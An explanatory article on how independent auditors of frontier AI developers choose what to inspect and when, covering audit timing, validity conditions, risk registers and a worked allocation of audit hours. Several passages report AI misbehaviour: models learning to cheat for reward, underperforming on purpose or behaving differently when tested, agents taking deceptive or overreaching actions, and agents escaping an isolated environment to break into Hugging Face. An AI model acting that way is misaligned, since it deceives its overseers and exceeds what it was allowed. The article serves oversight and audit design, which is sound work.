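# Risk-targeted and event-triggered audits of frontier AI developers

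## What auditors of AI developers inspect, and why they must choose

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains general-purpose AI models at or near the best current performance, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta. In an audit, people independent of the work use non-public information to test the company's claims or practices on safety and security. The purpose is assurance, which is justified confidence that a claim is true or a safeguard works, based on evidence an auditor has checked. A safeguard is any technical or organisational measure that prevents, detects or limits harm from a model, such as a filter on questions about nerve agents or a rule that two people must approve a release. These audits are new and few people can carry them out, so much of the difficulty is deciding what to inspect and when.

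### What counts as an audit

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) divides the work of an audit into verification and evaluation. Verification checks whether a specific claim is true, such as how much computing power a company says it used to train a model. Evaluation measures or describes the properties of a system or of the organisation that runs it.

A capability evaluation is a narrow kind of evaluation that establishes what a model can do. Researchers give the model a series of questions or scenarios and analyse its responses, as NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* describes. Auditors use the results as evidence, but they also have to ask whether the tested model is the one in use, and whether it underperformed on purpose. For example, METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that studies whether developers are on track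 to lose control of their most advanced AI systems, put an "assurance checklist" to OpenAI when it tested GPT-5 before release. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), the answers raised its confidence that the measured capabilities were not misleading. The checklist added no test results, so this extra confidence depended on how far METR could rely on OpenAI's answers.

A developer's own testing may draw on far better access than any outsider gets, but the company that judges whether a model is safe enough also has an incentive to release it. Brundage and colleagues describe internal pressure on safety teams to narrow their scope or sign off early. They do not count a company's internal audit department as independent either.

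In a government investigation, unlike an audit, the agency can compel documents and testimony, usually to find out whether someone broke a rule, and penalties may follow. Auditors of AI developers mostly work by agreement with the company. If the company refuses them something without good reason, Brundage and colleagues recommend that they draw an adverse inference. Government bodies also test models cooperatively, as the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation have both done before release, but that work is much closer to evaluation than to investigation.

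### One model, from first training to later updates

A training run is any continuous process of training, initial or later, that can change a model's capabilities and behaviour. For a language model it starts with pre-training, in which the model learns to predict the next word across a vast amount of text. Nobody knows in advance exactly which abilities will result, so a model may acquire useful knowledge of pathogens or software vulnerabilities before anyone has measured it. Pre-training also produces the weights, the numbers that encode what the model has learned, which are worth stealing. An auditor at this stage could test checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training, and inspect how the company stores and guards the weights. The auditor could also examine records of computing power, since a large block of unexplained use may point to a training run that the company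 has not disclosed.

In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the developer sets the model tasks and rewards success, which turns a text predictor into an agent that can work through long assignments with software tools. This can also teach the model to cheat, because a faked result sometimes earns the same reward as a real one. Models may also learn to recognise tests. In a statement quoted by NPR, OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam wrote that because models are aware of their situation, evaluators are losing the ability to assess them in settings where the models believe nobody is watching. The useful evidence from this stage is the tasks and reward rules, the training logs, the model's written reasoning, and a sequence of checkpoints that shows when a behaviour first appeared. Some outsiders now get some of this evidence. Under OpenAI's terms of November 2026, quoted by the blogger thezvi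 in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, assessors may see checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on what each evaluation needs.

The company then starts to use the model itself, often before or without releasing it publicly. This is called internal deployment. Internal tools may have broader permissions than the public product, and an agent that oversteps its instructions can now do so on the company's own systems. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which draws on access to the most capable internal models at four developers, found that agents facing hard tasks routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions to finish them or appear to finish them. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power. The harm can also reach other companies. OpenAI's agents escaped an isolated environment and broke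 into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts open-source models. An auditor could examine the agents' permissions, the logs of what they did, earlier incident reports, and whether the monitoring system's alarms reach a person who acts on them.

Release exposes the model to outsiders, some of whom will patiently try to defeat safeguards that worked with cooperative employees. Auditors can test the model with its safeguards off, which gives an idea of the worst case if they fail, and then with them on and under determined attack. They can also read the release checklist and the record of who approved what. It is also important to check that customers get the same version the auditors tested.

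After release, a model's weights may stay the same while nearly everything around them changes. Developers rewrite the model's standing instructions, swap filters, add tools and memory, and send some users' requests to different models. These changes can make an audit's conclusions less accurate, which Brundage and colleagues call configuration drift. They warn that a conclusion can become misleading in some respects within days or weeks. They want every conclusion to state its validity conditions, which are facts, such as the model version, that must stay true for the conclusion to hold. An auditor can then compare the log of changes against those conditions. If the developer trains the model further, auditors need to assess its capabilities and behaviour afresh.

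All of this describes a single model, but a developer has many at once, at different stages, including research models, previews for partners and versions tuned for one customer. An auditor can correctly find no problems with the flagship product and still miss a riskier model at the same developer.

### The main areas of risk

Developers have the most settled procedures for misuse in biology and cyber. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, surveyed its members' safety frameworks and found that each covers at least two of three domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; advanced cyberattacks; and dangerous autonomous behaviour. The frameworks typically rest on capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a developer (or a law) requires stronger safeguards or further review.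 For example, a company might set its threshold at the ability to help someone with little training make a known chemical weapon. Ordinary precautions are enough until a model crosses that threshold, after which the company must show that its safeguards reduce the risk enough before it deploys the model or trains it further. An auditor therefore has to test whether the company has correctly measured which side of the threshold the model is on and, if the model is over it, whether the safeguards work.

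The risk that agents will act against instructions is harder to audit. The Frontier Model Forum notes that this risk, unlike weapons or hacking, has no historical precedent and no established way to assess it. Evidence comes from how agents behave in tests and in daily use, and the two may differ. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on loss of control, told NPR that it is very difficult for evaluators to learn much from results beyond the settings they tested. He also thinks the evidence is now fairly strong that current systems do not game their tasks in pursuit of some very long-term goal. Together, these views suggest that evaluators can learn about present systems, but that their findings will soon be out of date.

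Theft of model weights can undo work in the other areas, because a thief can run the model without the company's filters or monitoring. Brundage and colleagues report that thieves have stolen research secrets from at least two frontier developers, and they suspect many unreported cases. Strong defenses on a public product are not evidence that the weights are secure, because a company may protect the two in quite different ways.

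Company decision-making can also fail, as when a company breaks its own release rule to meet a deadline or an employee sees a problem and keeps quiet. Brundage and colleagues treat governance as a part of the company to examine for every risk, alongside its models and computing hardware, rather than as a separate risk category. Testing a model will not detect these governance failures, so the auditor needs documents, interviews and staff who feel free to talk. Whether staff can talk freely is already in dispute. CNBC (2026) reported that OpenAI had dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information, and that two of them believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed their account.

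Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to look at harms such as emotional dependence on chatbots and the encouragement of self-harm, which developers' policies only partly cover.

### Few evaluators, little time

A few dozen organisations worldwide evaluate AI, according to an estimate Andrew Freedman of the policy nonprofit Fathom gave NPR. Not all of them could audit a company. Vals AI, for example, grew from eight employees to about 30 in 2026 and raised $40 million, but its business is building benchmarks for particular industries.

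METR is among the best known, but it is tiny compared with frontier AI developers, which employ thousands of people and have raised tens of billions of dollars. It had 20 employees in early 2024, according to TIME's *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI*. In October of that year, RAND (2024) announced that it and METR would share about $38 million in philanthropic funding to develop tests for frontier models. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* put METR's staff at 30 in April 2026. By October 2026, CNBC reported, METR still had fewer than 50 full-time staff, though it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, compared with $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024.

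METR now seems to be limited more by staff than by money. Brundage and colleagues loosely estimate that an audit lasting a few weeks to a few months costs $300,000 to $600,000, that a deeper one lasting months costs $1 million or more, and that continuous work with specialised verification costs several million dollars a year. At $1 million each, METR's new funding commitments would pay for about seventy of the deeper audits, far more than its staff of fewer than 50 could do. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reports that its chief executive, Beth Barnes, has said it struggles to hire enough researchers despite the new funds. The teams that work inside developers are correspondingly small. METR has six people with employee-level access at Anthropic, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*,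 and Apollo Research, another nonprofit evaluator, is sending six to OpenAI for four months.

Funding sources also limit who can do the work. Koivula and Tlaie (2025) warn in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* that small assessors can easily come to depend on the companies they assess. METR is funded by donations and a small contract with the European AI Office. It takes no funding from AI companies but accepts free use of their models, which it has acknowledged gives it a reason to stay on cordial terms with them. Anthropic pays directly for the evaluators it has brought in from the consulting firm Accenture, but argues that long-term funding should come from pooled or government sources.

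Auditors are also short of time. METR finished its pre-release evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, and by September OpenAI had moved on to Astra. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' abilities in biology, agreed to five business days with Astra before release and cut the scope of its assessment, but got only four. According to AEF-1, a voluntary standard for the conditions of independent evaluations, an evaluation often needs at least 20. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, another evaluator, told NPR that outsiders often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a release.

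### Four ways to decide when and where to look

An auditor in this position needs a rule for allocating limited time. Four such rules are each common in at least one field, and auditors can combine them. *Frontier AI Auditing*, for instance, proposes timing each check according to how fast its subject changes.

Under a calendar rule, the auditor returns at fixed intervals, such as every six or twelve months, regardless of what has happened in between. The rule does not specify what the auditor examines.

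In a risk-targeted audit, the auditor estimates how likely a failure is in each area and how much harm it would do, ranks the areas, and divides the available effort accordingly. The security of model weights might get three weeks, for example, and the public chat product three days. The ranking determines what the auditor inspects and can be used with any timetable.

An event-triggered audit begins or widens when something specified happens, such as an incident, a new training run or a change in safeguards. A rule fixed in advance defines the trigger, which can be an event, such as a break-in, or a measured value, such as a test score that passes a capability threshold.

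In continuous monitoring, software checks a stream of data, such as the configuration of a live product or the actions of agents inside the company, and alerts a person when something leaves an agreed range. The auditor decides at the start which streams to monitor and where to set the limits.

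## A 2026 proposal to match the timing of audits to the speed of change

*Frontier AI Auditing*, by Brundage and colleagues, proposes that auditors check each part of a developer about as often as it changes, because a company's rules for approving a release may stay the same for a year while its engineers can change a chatbot's filters in an afternoon. The paper also proposes that every audit conclusion stop being valid when the facts behind it change.

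The lead author, Miles Brundage, worked on policy at OpenAI before he co-founded the nonprofit AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI). He formally announced it in January 2026, according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026). In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage describes it as a think tank trying to make outside auditing of frontier AI "effective and universal". The paper came out with the launch and has coauthors at dozens of organisations. Much of it describes what auditors should do once the system is mature, and only some of it is possible now.

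### Three speeds of review

Governance, safety culture, release rules, incident response and general security change slowly. Brundage and colleagues suggest reviewing them in depth once or twice a year. An auditor might interview staff in several departments and compare the written policy with the records of recent releases. Such a review takes a long time, and repeating it a month later would usually find little new.

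Training runs, releases and incidents happen at particular moments, so each can trigger its own review. Reviewers check whether the company put its controls in place and made sound decisions about risk. After a release, for example, they might check whether the required tests finished before a manager signed the approval and whether anyone overrode a bad result. The proposal also includes notable new integrations as triggers, such as connecting a model to an outside service.

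The fastest changes are in how a live product behaves, how engineers have configured it and how people use it. No team of people could keep up with these, so the proposal leaves them to continuous monitoring, with limits set by what the auditors certified.

A lead auditor then combines the evidence from all three, because a problem at one speed may have its cause at another. For example, if staff ignore three monitoring alerts in a week, the fault is probably in the company's incident response, which the yearly review might not reach for months.

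However, the speed of change is a poor guide to importance. The rules on who may enter a data centre might change only once in two years, but that one change could expose the model weights to theft. Brundage and colleagues write that the effect on risk, the uncertainties and the desired level of confidence should also influence how often audits take place, but they give no method for weighing these against speed. An auditor with five trigger events and enough staff for two reviews would still need to rank the events by risk.

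### How a conclusion loses its validity

Automatic downgrading starts with the auditor listing validity conditions alongside the written conclusion, such as the model version, the safety configuration and how people access the model. The auditor also states in advance which changes would be material, meaning large enough to require a new evaluation.

From then on, someone has to keep a current record of whether each condition still holds. The company tells the auditor about planned changes, and monitoring software should catch changes that nobody reported. When a material change happens, the auditor flags the conclusion or lowers its status until a review is complete. The review can be limited to the claims that the change affects. The auditor can then restore, narrow or withdraw the conclusion.

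Brundage and colleagues also allow for a simpler version in which a conclusion expires on a fixed date. For the longer term, they suggest a public tracker of each company's auditor and recent audit conclusions, updated after material changes.

The automatic part matters because the people who would otherwise decide have reasons to wait. A company doesn't want to announce that its audit no longer applies, and an auditor may not want to upset a client. Under an automatic rule, the audit's conclusion lapses, and the company then has to show that the claim still holds.

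Other industries have similar arrangements. Organisations with an information-security certificate must maintain their controls continuously and correct weaknesses when conditions change. In European aviation, an organisation must seek an amendment to its approval if it changes so much that it no longer meets the approval's requirements. These precedents are only partly reassuring because, as the proposal acknowledges, developers may update AI systems far more often than other regulated industries update their products.

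### One invented conclusion and three changes

Suppose that in March, auditors conclude from two tests that members of the public can't use a developer's chatbot to break into well-defended company networks. With the filters off, version 4.1 of the model solved 12 of 40 hacking exercises, all of them easy. With the filters on, hired attackers tricked the chatbot into giving forbidden help in 2 of 200 attempts. The auditors list three validity conditions: the model is version 4.1, the filters have their March settings, and the chatbot can write text but can't run programs.

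In April the developer trains the model further on programming tasks and releases the result as version 4.2. This should void the whole conclusion. The new model may solve more than 12 of the exercises, and it may respond differently to tricks that failed in March, so neither test result is reliable any more. If version 4.2 had the same weights as 4.1 and differed only in name, the auditors could confirm this and keep the conclusion.

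Now suppose that the developer leaves the model unchanged but loosens the filters, because security professionals have complained that the chatbot refuses harmless questions. The conclusion should again lose its status, but the auditors only need to repeat the 200 attacks. The 12 solved exercises came from tests with no filters, so that result still describes the model. If the developer tightened the filters instead, a new check would be less urgent, and the conclusion could reasonably stand while the auditors confirmed that the new filters worked as the developer described.

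The third change is a new tool permission that lets the chatbot run programs and connect to outside computers. This change should also void the whole conclusion, though an auditor who checked only the model and the filters would miss it, because both are the same as in March. In March the chatbot could suggest an attack, but a person had to carry it out. Now the chatbot can try an attack, read the error message and try again, which may let it solve exercises that it failed before. Filters that examine one message at a time may also miss an attack made up of many harmless-looking steps. Brundage and colleagues warn that safe components can make an unsafe whole, for instance when a model that refuses harmful requests in a chat becomes part of a system that links many tool calls. Permission to use a calculator would not have the same effect, so it shouldn't void anything.

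The developer might instead give the new permission only to an agent that its own engineers use. The conclusion about the public chatbot would still be true, but anyone who read it as a conclusion about the whole company would be misled. This is one reason the authors want auditors to assess whole companies. Brundage was still making that case in April 2026, when he and Rozenshtein discussed moving the focus of audits from individual models to the organisations that build them (Rozenshtein and Brundage, 2026, in *Scaling Laws*).

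### What auditors can see at each assurance level

Auditors' access determines whether they would learn of these changes. Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels, which describe how much confidence an audit can support. Higher levels require longer audits and deeper access.

| Level | Length of the work | What auditors can see | How they learn of changes | Authors' view of readiness, January 2026 |
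|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | One system, through its ordinary interface, and a few internal documents | Mostly from the company | Achievable now |
| 2, moderate | Several months or more | One or more systems, with samples of logs, internal records and staff interviews | Some monitoring, including checks that the model in use is the one they tested | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
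| 3, high | Several years | Any system, record or decision, including model weights | Extensive monitoring, and review of major decisions as the company makes them | Very difficult today, possibly early 2027 |
| 4, very high | Continuous | All of this, plus the computing hardware and short-notice visits to sites | Tamper-evident records that can expose deliberate deception | Infeasible today, possibly late 2027 |

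The authors call level 4 infeasible today and level 3 at least very difficult. Their dates for both are uncertain and depend on large investments beginning soon. For now, they recommend level 1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. Level 1 pilots have already taken place, and the authors cite METR's 2025 review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk as an example.

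One weakness of the proposal is that its most useful feature for a fast-changing product, certificates that downgrade automatically, first appears at level 3, which auditors can't yet easily reach.

At level 1, the auditors of the invented chatbot would probably learn about version 4.2 from the public announcement, but might never hear about the looser filters. The proposal acknowledges that level 1 conclusions have a short half-life, and its sample conclusion covers only what auditors found during a three-week evaluation. An expiry date is probably the best available substitute for automatic downgrading at this level, since it works even if nobody tells the auditors about a change.

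Level 2 auditors can also compare statistical signatures, which are patterns in a model's outputs that help identify it, to check whether customers are getting the model that the auditors tested. This might reveal that a developer had quietly replaced version 4.1, but it might not reveal the change to the filters. Brundage and colleagues note that little research has examined whether these methods can reliably detect new filters or new standing instructions, which are among the easiest things for a developer to change.

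The proposal describes two ways to improve on this. The low-tech way is to place auditors inside the company with roughly the access that employees have, as US regulators already do at the most important financial institutions and at nuclear power plants. These auditors can hear about a change before it happens, but they need careful vetting, and few people are qualified.

The high-tech way is to build equipment that reports changes without revealing much else. A data diode, a connection that lets information travel in only one direction, could send auditors a small, agreed set of signals from a data centre without letting anyone send commands back in. Developers could also publish a cryptographic commitment, a kind of digital fingerprint that would no longer match if someone secretly altered the system. The authors say that such methods need to become much more efficient before developers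 can use them at scale, but they want the leading companies to start piloting level 3, and later level 4, without waiting for the technology to mature.

### Deciding which changes are material

Even if monitoring detected every change, someone would still have to decide which changes mattered. Brundage and colleagues admit that there is no consensus on what should trigger a new certification. They contrast this with financial auditing, which has established thresholds for materiality. Accountants can compare an error with a company's profit because both are amounts of money, but there is no common unit for comparing a looser filter with a gain in hacking skill. Some laws now define a material change for their own purposes, but an auditor can't use those definitions to determine whether a particular test result still holds.

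If auditors set the threshold for voiding their conclusions too low, trivial updates will void them all the time. Scarce evaluators would spend their days repeating tests, and customers would soon stop paying attention to downgrades. A developer might even delay a security fix to avoid losing its certificate. Brundage and colleagues tell auditors to avoid over-reacting, and they suggest that auditors set clear criteria in advance and companies give warning of upcoming changes. This is sensible, but it assumes that auditors can write good criteria, and nobody has agreed on what those are.

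A high bar creates the opposite problem, because many small changes can add up. Suppose attackers succeeded in 1% of attempts in March, and the auditors count a rise of one percentage point as material. The developer then loosens the filters every month, adding half a point each time. If the auditors compare each month with the one before, no change is material, yet after six months attackers succeed in 4% of attempts. If they used March as the baseline throughout, the second change would void the conclusion.

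The proposal acknowledges that changes in behaviour may be subtle or gradual, and it calls for investment in automated monitoring and work towards a consensus on materiality. It doesn't specify which baseline auditors should use, but the example suggests that it should always be the version they tested. Using that baseline would also discourage a developer from splitting one large change into several small ones to stay under the limit. The proposal raises this worry in a general form by citing Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become less useful once people have a reason to aim for it.

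A good baseline doesn't remove the trade-off between false alarms and missed changes. Suppose the auditors repeat the 200 attacks every week and void the conclusion if six or more succeed. If the true success rate stays at 1%, chance alone would void the conclusion a little less than once a year. But if the true rate doubled to 2%, a single week's test would have only about a 21% chance of catching the change. Lowering the threshold to four successes would raise that chance to about 57%, but it would also cause about seven false alarms a year.

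More testing reduces both missed changes and false alarms. With 2,000 attacks a week and a limit of 32 successes, the auditors would catch the doubling in about nine weeks out of ten, with less than one false alarm every two years. The proposal's case for automation is therefore stronger than its advice not to over-react, because automation makes tests cheaper and so lets auditors run more of them. The case is weaker for things that auditors can't test thousands of times, such as whether managers still take safety staff seriously.

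Someone also has to decide which changes are material. Brundage and colleagues argue that monitoring for changes is in a company's own interest because it helps the company avoid accidentally making its product worse. That is plausible for accidents but much less convincing when a company loosens a filter on purpose because customers dislike it, since the company then has a reason to call the change minor. Brundage and colleagues propose an independent body to set standards for AI auditors and discipline them, modelled on the one that oversees the auditors of public companies in the United States. Such a body could decide what counts as material, but it would need government backing and doesn't yet exist for AI.

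Auditors can avoid some of these decisions by leaving a margin in their conclusions. They could test whether the filters would still be adequate for a somewhat more capable model and state how much improvement the conclusion can tolerate. METR did something related in its 2025 assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. According to Brundage and colleagues, METR's risk analysis included a projection of future OpenAI models that drew on the company's private statements about what it expected. A conclusion with such a margin could remain valid through several small updates, but only if the projection is right, and a single training run might produce enough improvement to exceed the margin.

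## An audit plan ranked by risk, worked through with numbers

Internal auditors at banks and other large companies have more to inspect than they have time for, so they rank the work by risk, a standard procedure called risk-based planning. An internal audit department checks whether a company's controls work and reports to the board rather than to the managers it inspects. Schuett argued for such departments at AI developers in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023), but conceded that senior management can capture them. In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025), Gomez, Buick and colleagues described how one might operate, including how it would choose what to inspect.

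These auditors are not independent of the company, but outside auditors can use the same planning method if they see enough of the company to list its risks.

### From a list of risks to a plan in days

Gomez and colleagues take five stages of planning from the standards of the Institute of Internal Auditors, a global professional association. The auditors first learn the company's aims, strategy and appetite for risk, mostly from board papers and its published safety framework.

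Next they build a risk register, which is a list of what could go wrong, and rate each item by likelihood and impact. The ratings should reflect the risk that remains with existing controls in place. An illustrative register rates three risks at 15: an outsider using the model for a catastrophic cyberattack, a state stealing the model weights, and the model helping someone build a weapon of mass destruction. A capability test that misses a dangerous ability gets 10, and staff misusing an unreleased model gets 8. The register also records whether each risk is rising and when someone last assessed it.

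In the third stage, the auditors list the controls they could audit for each risk. For the cyberattack, they trace how it could happen and mark each point where a control should stop it. The company should discover the model's hacking ability in testing, weigh it before release, filter out dangerous answers, notice any misuse that gets through, and respond. Some of these controls, such as incident response, protect against several risks, so auditing them can be worth more than it would seem from looking at any one risk.

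The fourth stage is the plan, which the board approves. It lists the controls to inspect, with dates, working days and the skills required. The sample plan allots 100 days in the first quarter to the company's tests of hacking ability, 100 days in the second to the filter, and 80 days in the third to incident response.

Finally, the auditors carry out the plan by checking whether each control is well designed and works in practice. They report to management and the board, and follow up on repairs. In one sample finding, the company had deleted important logs under its standard retention rules before anyone could investigate an incident. An auditor who read only the written response procedure could easily have missed this.

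These stages produce a ranking but no rule for turning it into hours. A risk rated 15 isn't necessarily one and a half times as bad as a risk rated 10, and the sample plan includes no reason for giving the filter 20 more days than incident response.

### How quickly findings go out of date

Gomez and colleagues sort audits into three layers and estimate how quickly the assurance from each one decays.

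| Layer | What auditors examine | How fast assurance decays | Suitable timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Dangerous abilities, and whether filters and refusals hold up under attack | Fast, because models and methods of attack keep changing | Quarterly or twice a year for the riskiest areas |
| System | Access controls, monitoring, security of model weights, incident response | At a medium rate | Yearly for stable controls, continuous where software can do the checking |
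| Governance | Who can approve or stop a release, and how concerns reach the board | Slowly | Yearly |

The timing is similar to what Brundage and colleagues propose. Each layer of auditing misses something. Model tests don't show whether a thief could copy the weights. A system audit can establish that staff would notice a successful attack on the filter, but not how often such attacks succeed. Governance audits are the cheapest and their findings stay valid longest, but a company can have sound procedures on paper while its technical controls fail. Before its 2017 data breach, the credit agency Equifax had risk registers and incident policies but left known software flaws unrepaired, and attackers exploited them.

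Across industries, auditors typically visit high-risk areas once a year and low-risk areas every two or three years. Gomez and colleagues suggest more frequent audits after a safety incident, an unexpected gain in capability or a crossed threshold. For problems that can't wait for the next scheduled audit, they recommend rapid reviews, which take six to eight weeks and provide only limited assurance. They also cite an estimate that major models come out about every 110 days, so one rapid review would last about 40% to 50% of the time between releases. A rapid review is far too slow for an evaluator who gets two weeks' notice of a release, but it could work well after an incident or a change in how the company trains its models.

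Continuous auditing by software is much faster, but it is expensive to set up, and someone then has to audit the software itself.

Updating the plan takes far fewer resources than carrying it out, because it mostly takes the chief auditor's time. Gomez and colleagues therefore consider a yearly plan, updated at set points such as every quarter, the minimum for a frontier developer. Priorities can change quickly. In their example, Anthropic reported cyberattacks in August 2025 in which people closely directed its model, and by November it was reporting a state-sponsored campaign in which AI did most of the work.

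### Splitting 600 hours between three areas

An auditor can use search theory to turn a risk ranking into hours of audit work. US Navy researchers developed the theory during the Second World War to find submarines. They had limited time, several places to look, and equipment that could miss a submarine even in the right place. *The true detection probability versus the subjective detection probability* (Hong, 2026) sets out the general solution, which also applies to an auditor looking for defective safeguards.

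The following example is invented. An audit team has 600 hours, or 75 working days, to divide between a developer's safeguards against public misuse, its containment of agents during training, and its release governance. The team gives each area a value:

v = (probability of a defective safeguard) × (loss if it fails)

For misuse safeguards, the team estimates a 30% chance of a defect and a loss of $100 million, so v is 30, in millions of dollars. Containment has a 5% chance of a defect and a loss of $200 million, so v is 10. Release governance has a 10% chance of a defect and a loss of $40 million, so v is 4.

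If a defect exists, the chance of finding it in h hours of work is 1 − exp(−kh), where k measures how easy defects are to find. In *On the true detection probability of the uniformly optimal search plan* (2023), Hong describes this form as one of the most frequently used. With k = 0.01, the chance is 63% after 100 hours, 86% after 200 and 95% after 300, so each extra hour adds less than the one before.

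Assume that the developer repairs every defect the team finds. The audit then prevents an expected loss of v(1 − exp(−kh)) in each area, and one more hour there adds about kv × exp(−kh). In the best split, this gain has to be the same in every area that gets any hours. If an hour were worth more in containment than in misuse safeguards, the team could move an hour across and prevent more loss. Calling the shared gain λ (lambda) gives

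kv × exp(−kh) = λ

and solving for h gives

h = (1/k) ln(kv/λ)

The team lowers λ until the hours add up to 600. That happens at λ ≈ 0.0144, so the last hour in each area prevents about $14,400 of expected loss.

Because k is the same for all three areas, the hours can also be computed without λ. Each area gets an equal share of 200 hours plus 100 × ln(v/10.6), where 10.6 is the geometric mean of the three values (the cube root of 30 × 10 × 4). Misuse safeguards gain 104 hours, containment loses 6 and release governance loses 98.

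Now suppose the developer begins a new training run in which agents get more powerful tools. The team raises its estimate of the chance that containment is defective from 5% to 20%, which raises the area's value from 10 to 40.

| Area | Value before | Hours before | Chance of finding a defect | Value after | Hours after | Chance of finding a defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse safeguards | 30 | 304 | 95% | 30 | 258 | 92% |
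| Containment | 10 | 194 | 86% | 40 | 286 | 94% |
| Release governance | 4 | 102 | 64% | 4 | 56 | 43% |

In the original plan, misuse safeguards are worth seven and a half times as much as release governance but get only three times the hours, because the early hours in any area are the most productive. Dividing the hours in proportion to value would leave about $5.4 million of expected loss undetected, compared with $4.3 million under the best split and $6.0 million if the team gave each area 200 hours.

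After the new training run, the old plan would leave $8.6 million undetected, and the new plan would leave $6.8 million. Adding 139 hours to containment without changing the other two areas would bring the figure back down to $4.3 million. An auditor who expects triggers like this one during the year therefore has a reason to keep some hours in reserve.

### How wrong the estimates can be

The split depends on the logarithm of each value, so it changes slowly. Doubling the estimated risk of any one area moves about 46 hours to it, 23 from each of the others. If containment is worth 10 and the team puts it at 20, the plan leaves $4.5 million undetected instead of $4.3 million, or 5% more. If the team doubles all three values by mistake, the split doesn't change.

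Larger errors are more costly, especially underestimates. If the team puts containment at 100 instead of 10, it leaves $6.5 million in losses undetected and would have done better with an equal split. If it puts containment at 1, the area gets only 40 hours and the undetected loss rises to $8.0 million. A team that is very unsure about an area should probably lean towards the higher estimate.

Hong also points out that the formula maximises the chance of detection calculated from the searcher's own estimates, so another plan may have a better chance of finding the target where it really is. No method can guarantee the plan with the best true chance, because that plan would put all the effort where the target is, and the searcher would need to know that location already.

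### Where the model fails

A risk that nobody has listed gets no audit hours. Hong proves that the true chance of detection approaches certainty as effort grows without limit, but only if the target is somewhere the searcher considered possible. If the real defect is in an outside contractor's test software and the team has listed only its three areas, more hours on those areas won't find it.

Some defects are harder to find. Suppose agents behave well whenever they recognise a test, so that containment defects take four times as much work to find. With the original values, the formula gives containment 203 hours, almost the same as before, but the chance of finding a defect there falls from 86% to 40%. If the defects are ten times as hard to find, containment gets only 101 hours and the chance is about 10%. The formula is working correctly in both cases, because it assigns hours where they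 find the most expected loss. But current methods may be worst at finding the most worrying defects, and a team following the formula would spend less time on them. Better methods may help more here than more hours. Some defects may not be detectable with any amount of testing, in which case the chance of detection levels off below 100%.

Areas with low values can get no audit hours. In the original plan, the cutoff is $1.4 million, and after the new training run it rises to $2.3 million. A fourth area worth $2 million would have got about 25 hours before the run and none after it. Short audits are even more selective. With the original values, the first 110 hours all go to misuse safeguards, and release governance gets nothing until the budget passes about 293 hours. Three people working for four days, the time SecureBio had with Astra, would have 96 hours and would examine only misuse safeguards.

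Auditors find nothing in an area they spend no hours on, so a risk estimate that is too low can go uncorrected from one plan to the next. Inspecting a few areas at random would help check the ranking.

The model's assumption that the first hour is the most productive is also doubtful. Auditors usually spend their first days getting access and learning how the systems work, which could use up most of the 56 hours for release governance. It might be better to skip release governance this time and audit it properly next time, as long as someone makes sure that the next audit happens.

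Finally, the formula can give a high value to an area where an audit would reveal little. If the team already knew that the filter was defective, the probability in v would be 100% and the filter would get even more hours, although it would need repair, not a search. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) suggests spending assessment effort where it could most change the estimate of the risk. By that standard, an area with a 50% chance of a defect may deserve more attention than one with a 95% chance, even if the formula gives it a lower value.

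### Where the numbers could come from

Murray and colleagues at the research organisation SaferAI estimate losses by breaking them into parts. They choose a scenario, such as a certain type of criminal attacking a certain type of company, and describe it by the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that each step succeeds, and the damage from a successful attack. They first estimate these parts for attacks made without AI, using historical data where it exists. Experts then judge how each part would change if a model reached a given score on a benchmark. A computer combines their answers by repeatedly drawing random values from the experts' ranges, which produces a range of yearly damage instead of a single figure.

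This could help an auditor estimate the loss in v, at least for misuse, but the auditor also needs the probability that a particular company's safeguard is defective. Earlier audits are one source of evidence about that probability. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) recommends Bayesian methods, which start from an expert's estimate and revise it as evidence comes in. In the example above, if the team starts with a 20% chance that containment is defective and finds nothing in 200 hours of searching, the chance falls to about 3%. A new training run would make much of that evidence obsolete, so the estimate should rise again.

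The largest test of the SaferAI approach so far is in cybersecurity. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) built risk models for nine kinds of attack. For one of these, they asked nine security experts to estimate the effect of AI, in two rounds with a discussion in between. The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers and the damage, than about the chance that a step would succeed. They also disagreed more as the benchmark tasks got harder. Both patterns are a problem for audit planning, because losses are quantities and the AI models that most need an audit are the ones that can do the hardest tasks. The team also had language models stand in for experts, and these tended to give lower estimates of quantities and express less uncertainty. Murray and colleagues advise against using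 the study's exact numbers to make decisions yet.

Critics object, with good support, that numbers like these give false precision. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, drew on a workshop of 22 experts and found no consensus on which methods to use. They warn that adding detail to a model can create a "false sense of accuracy" when the data are poor. Nobody can check the models against outcomes in the usual way, because the catastrophes they describe haven't happened. Many estimates may also be lower bounds, because modellers can cover only some of the ways harm might occur.

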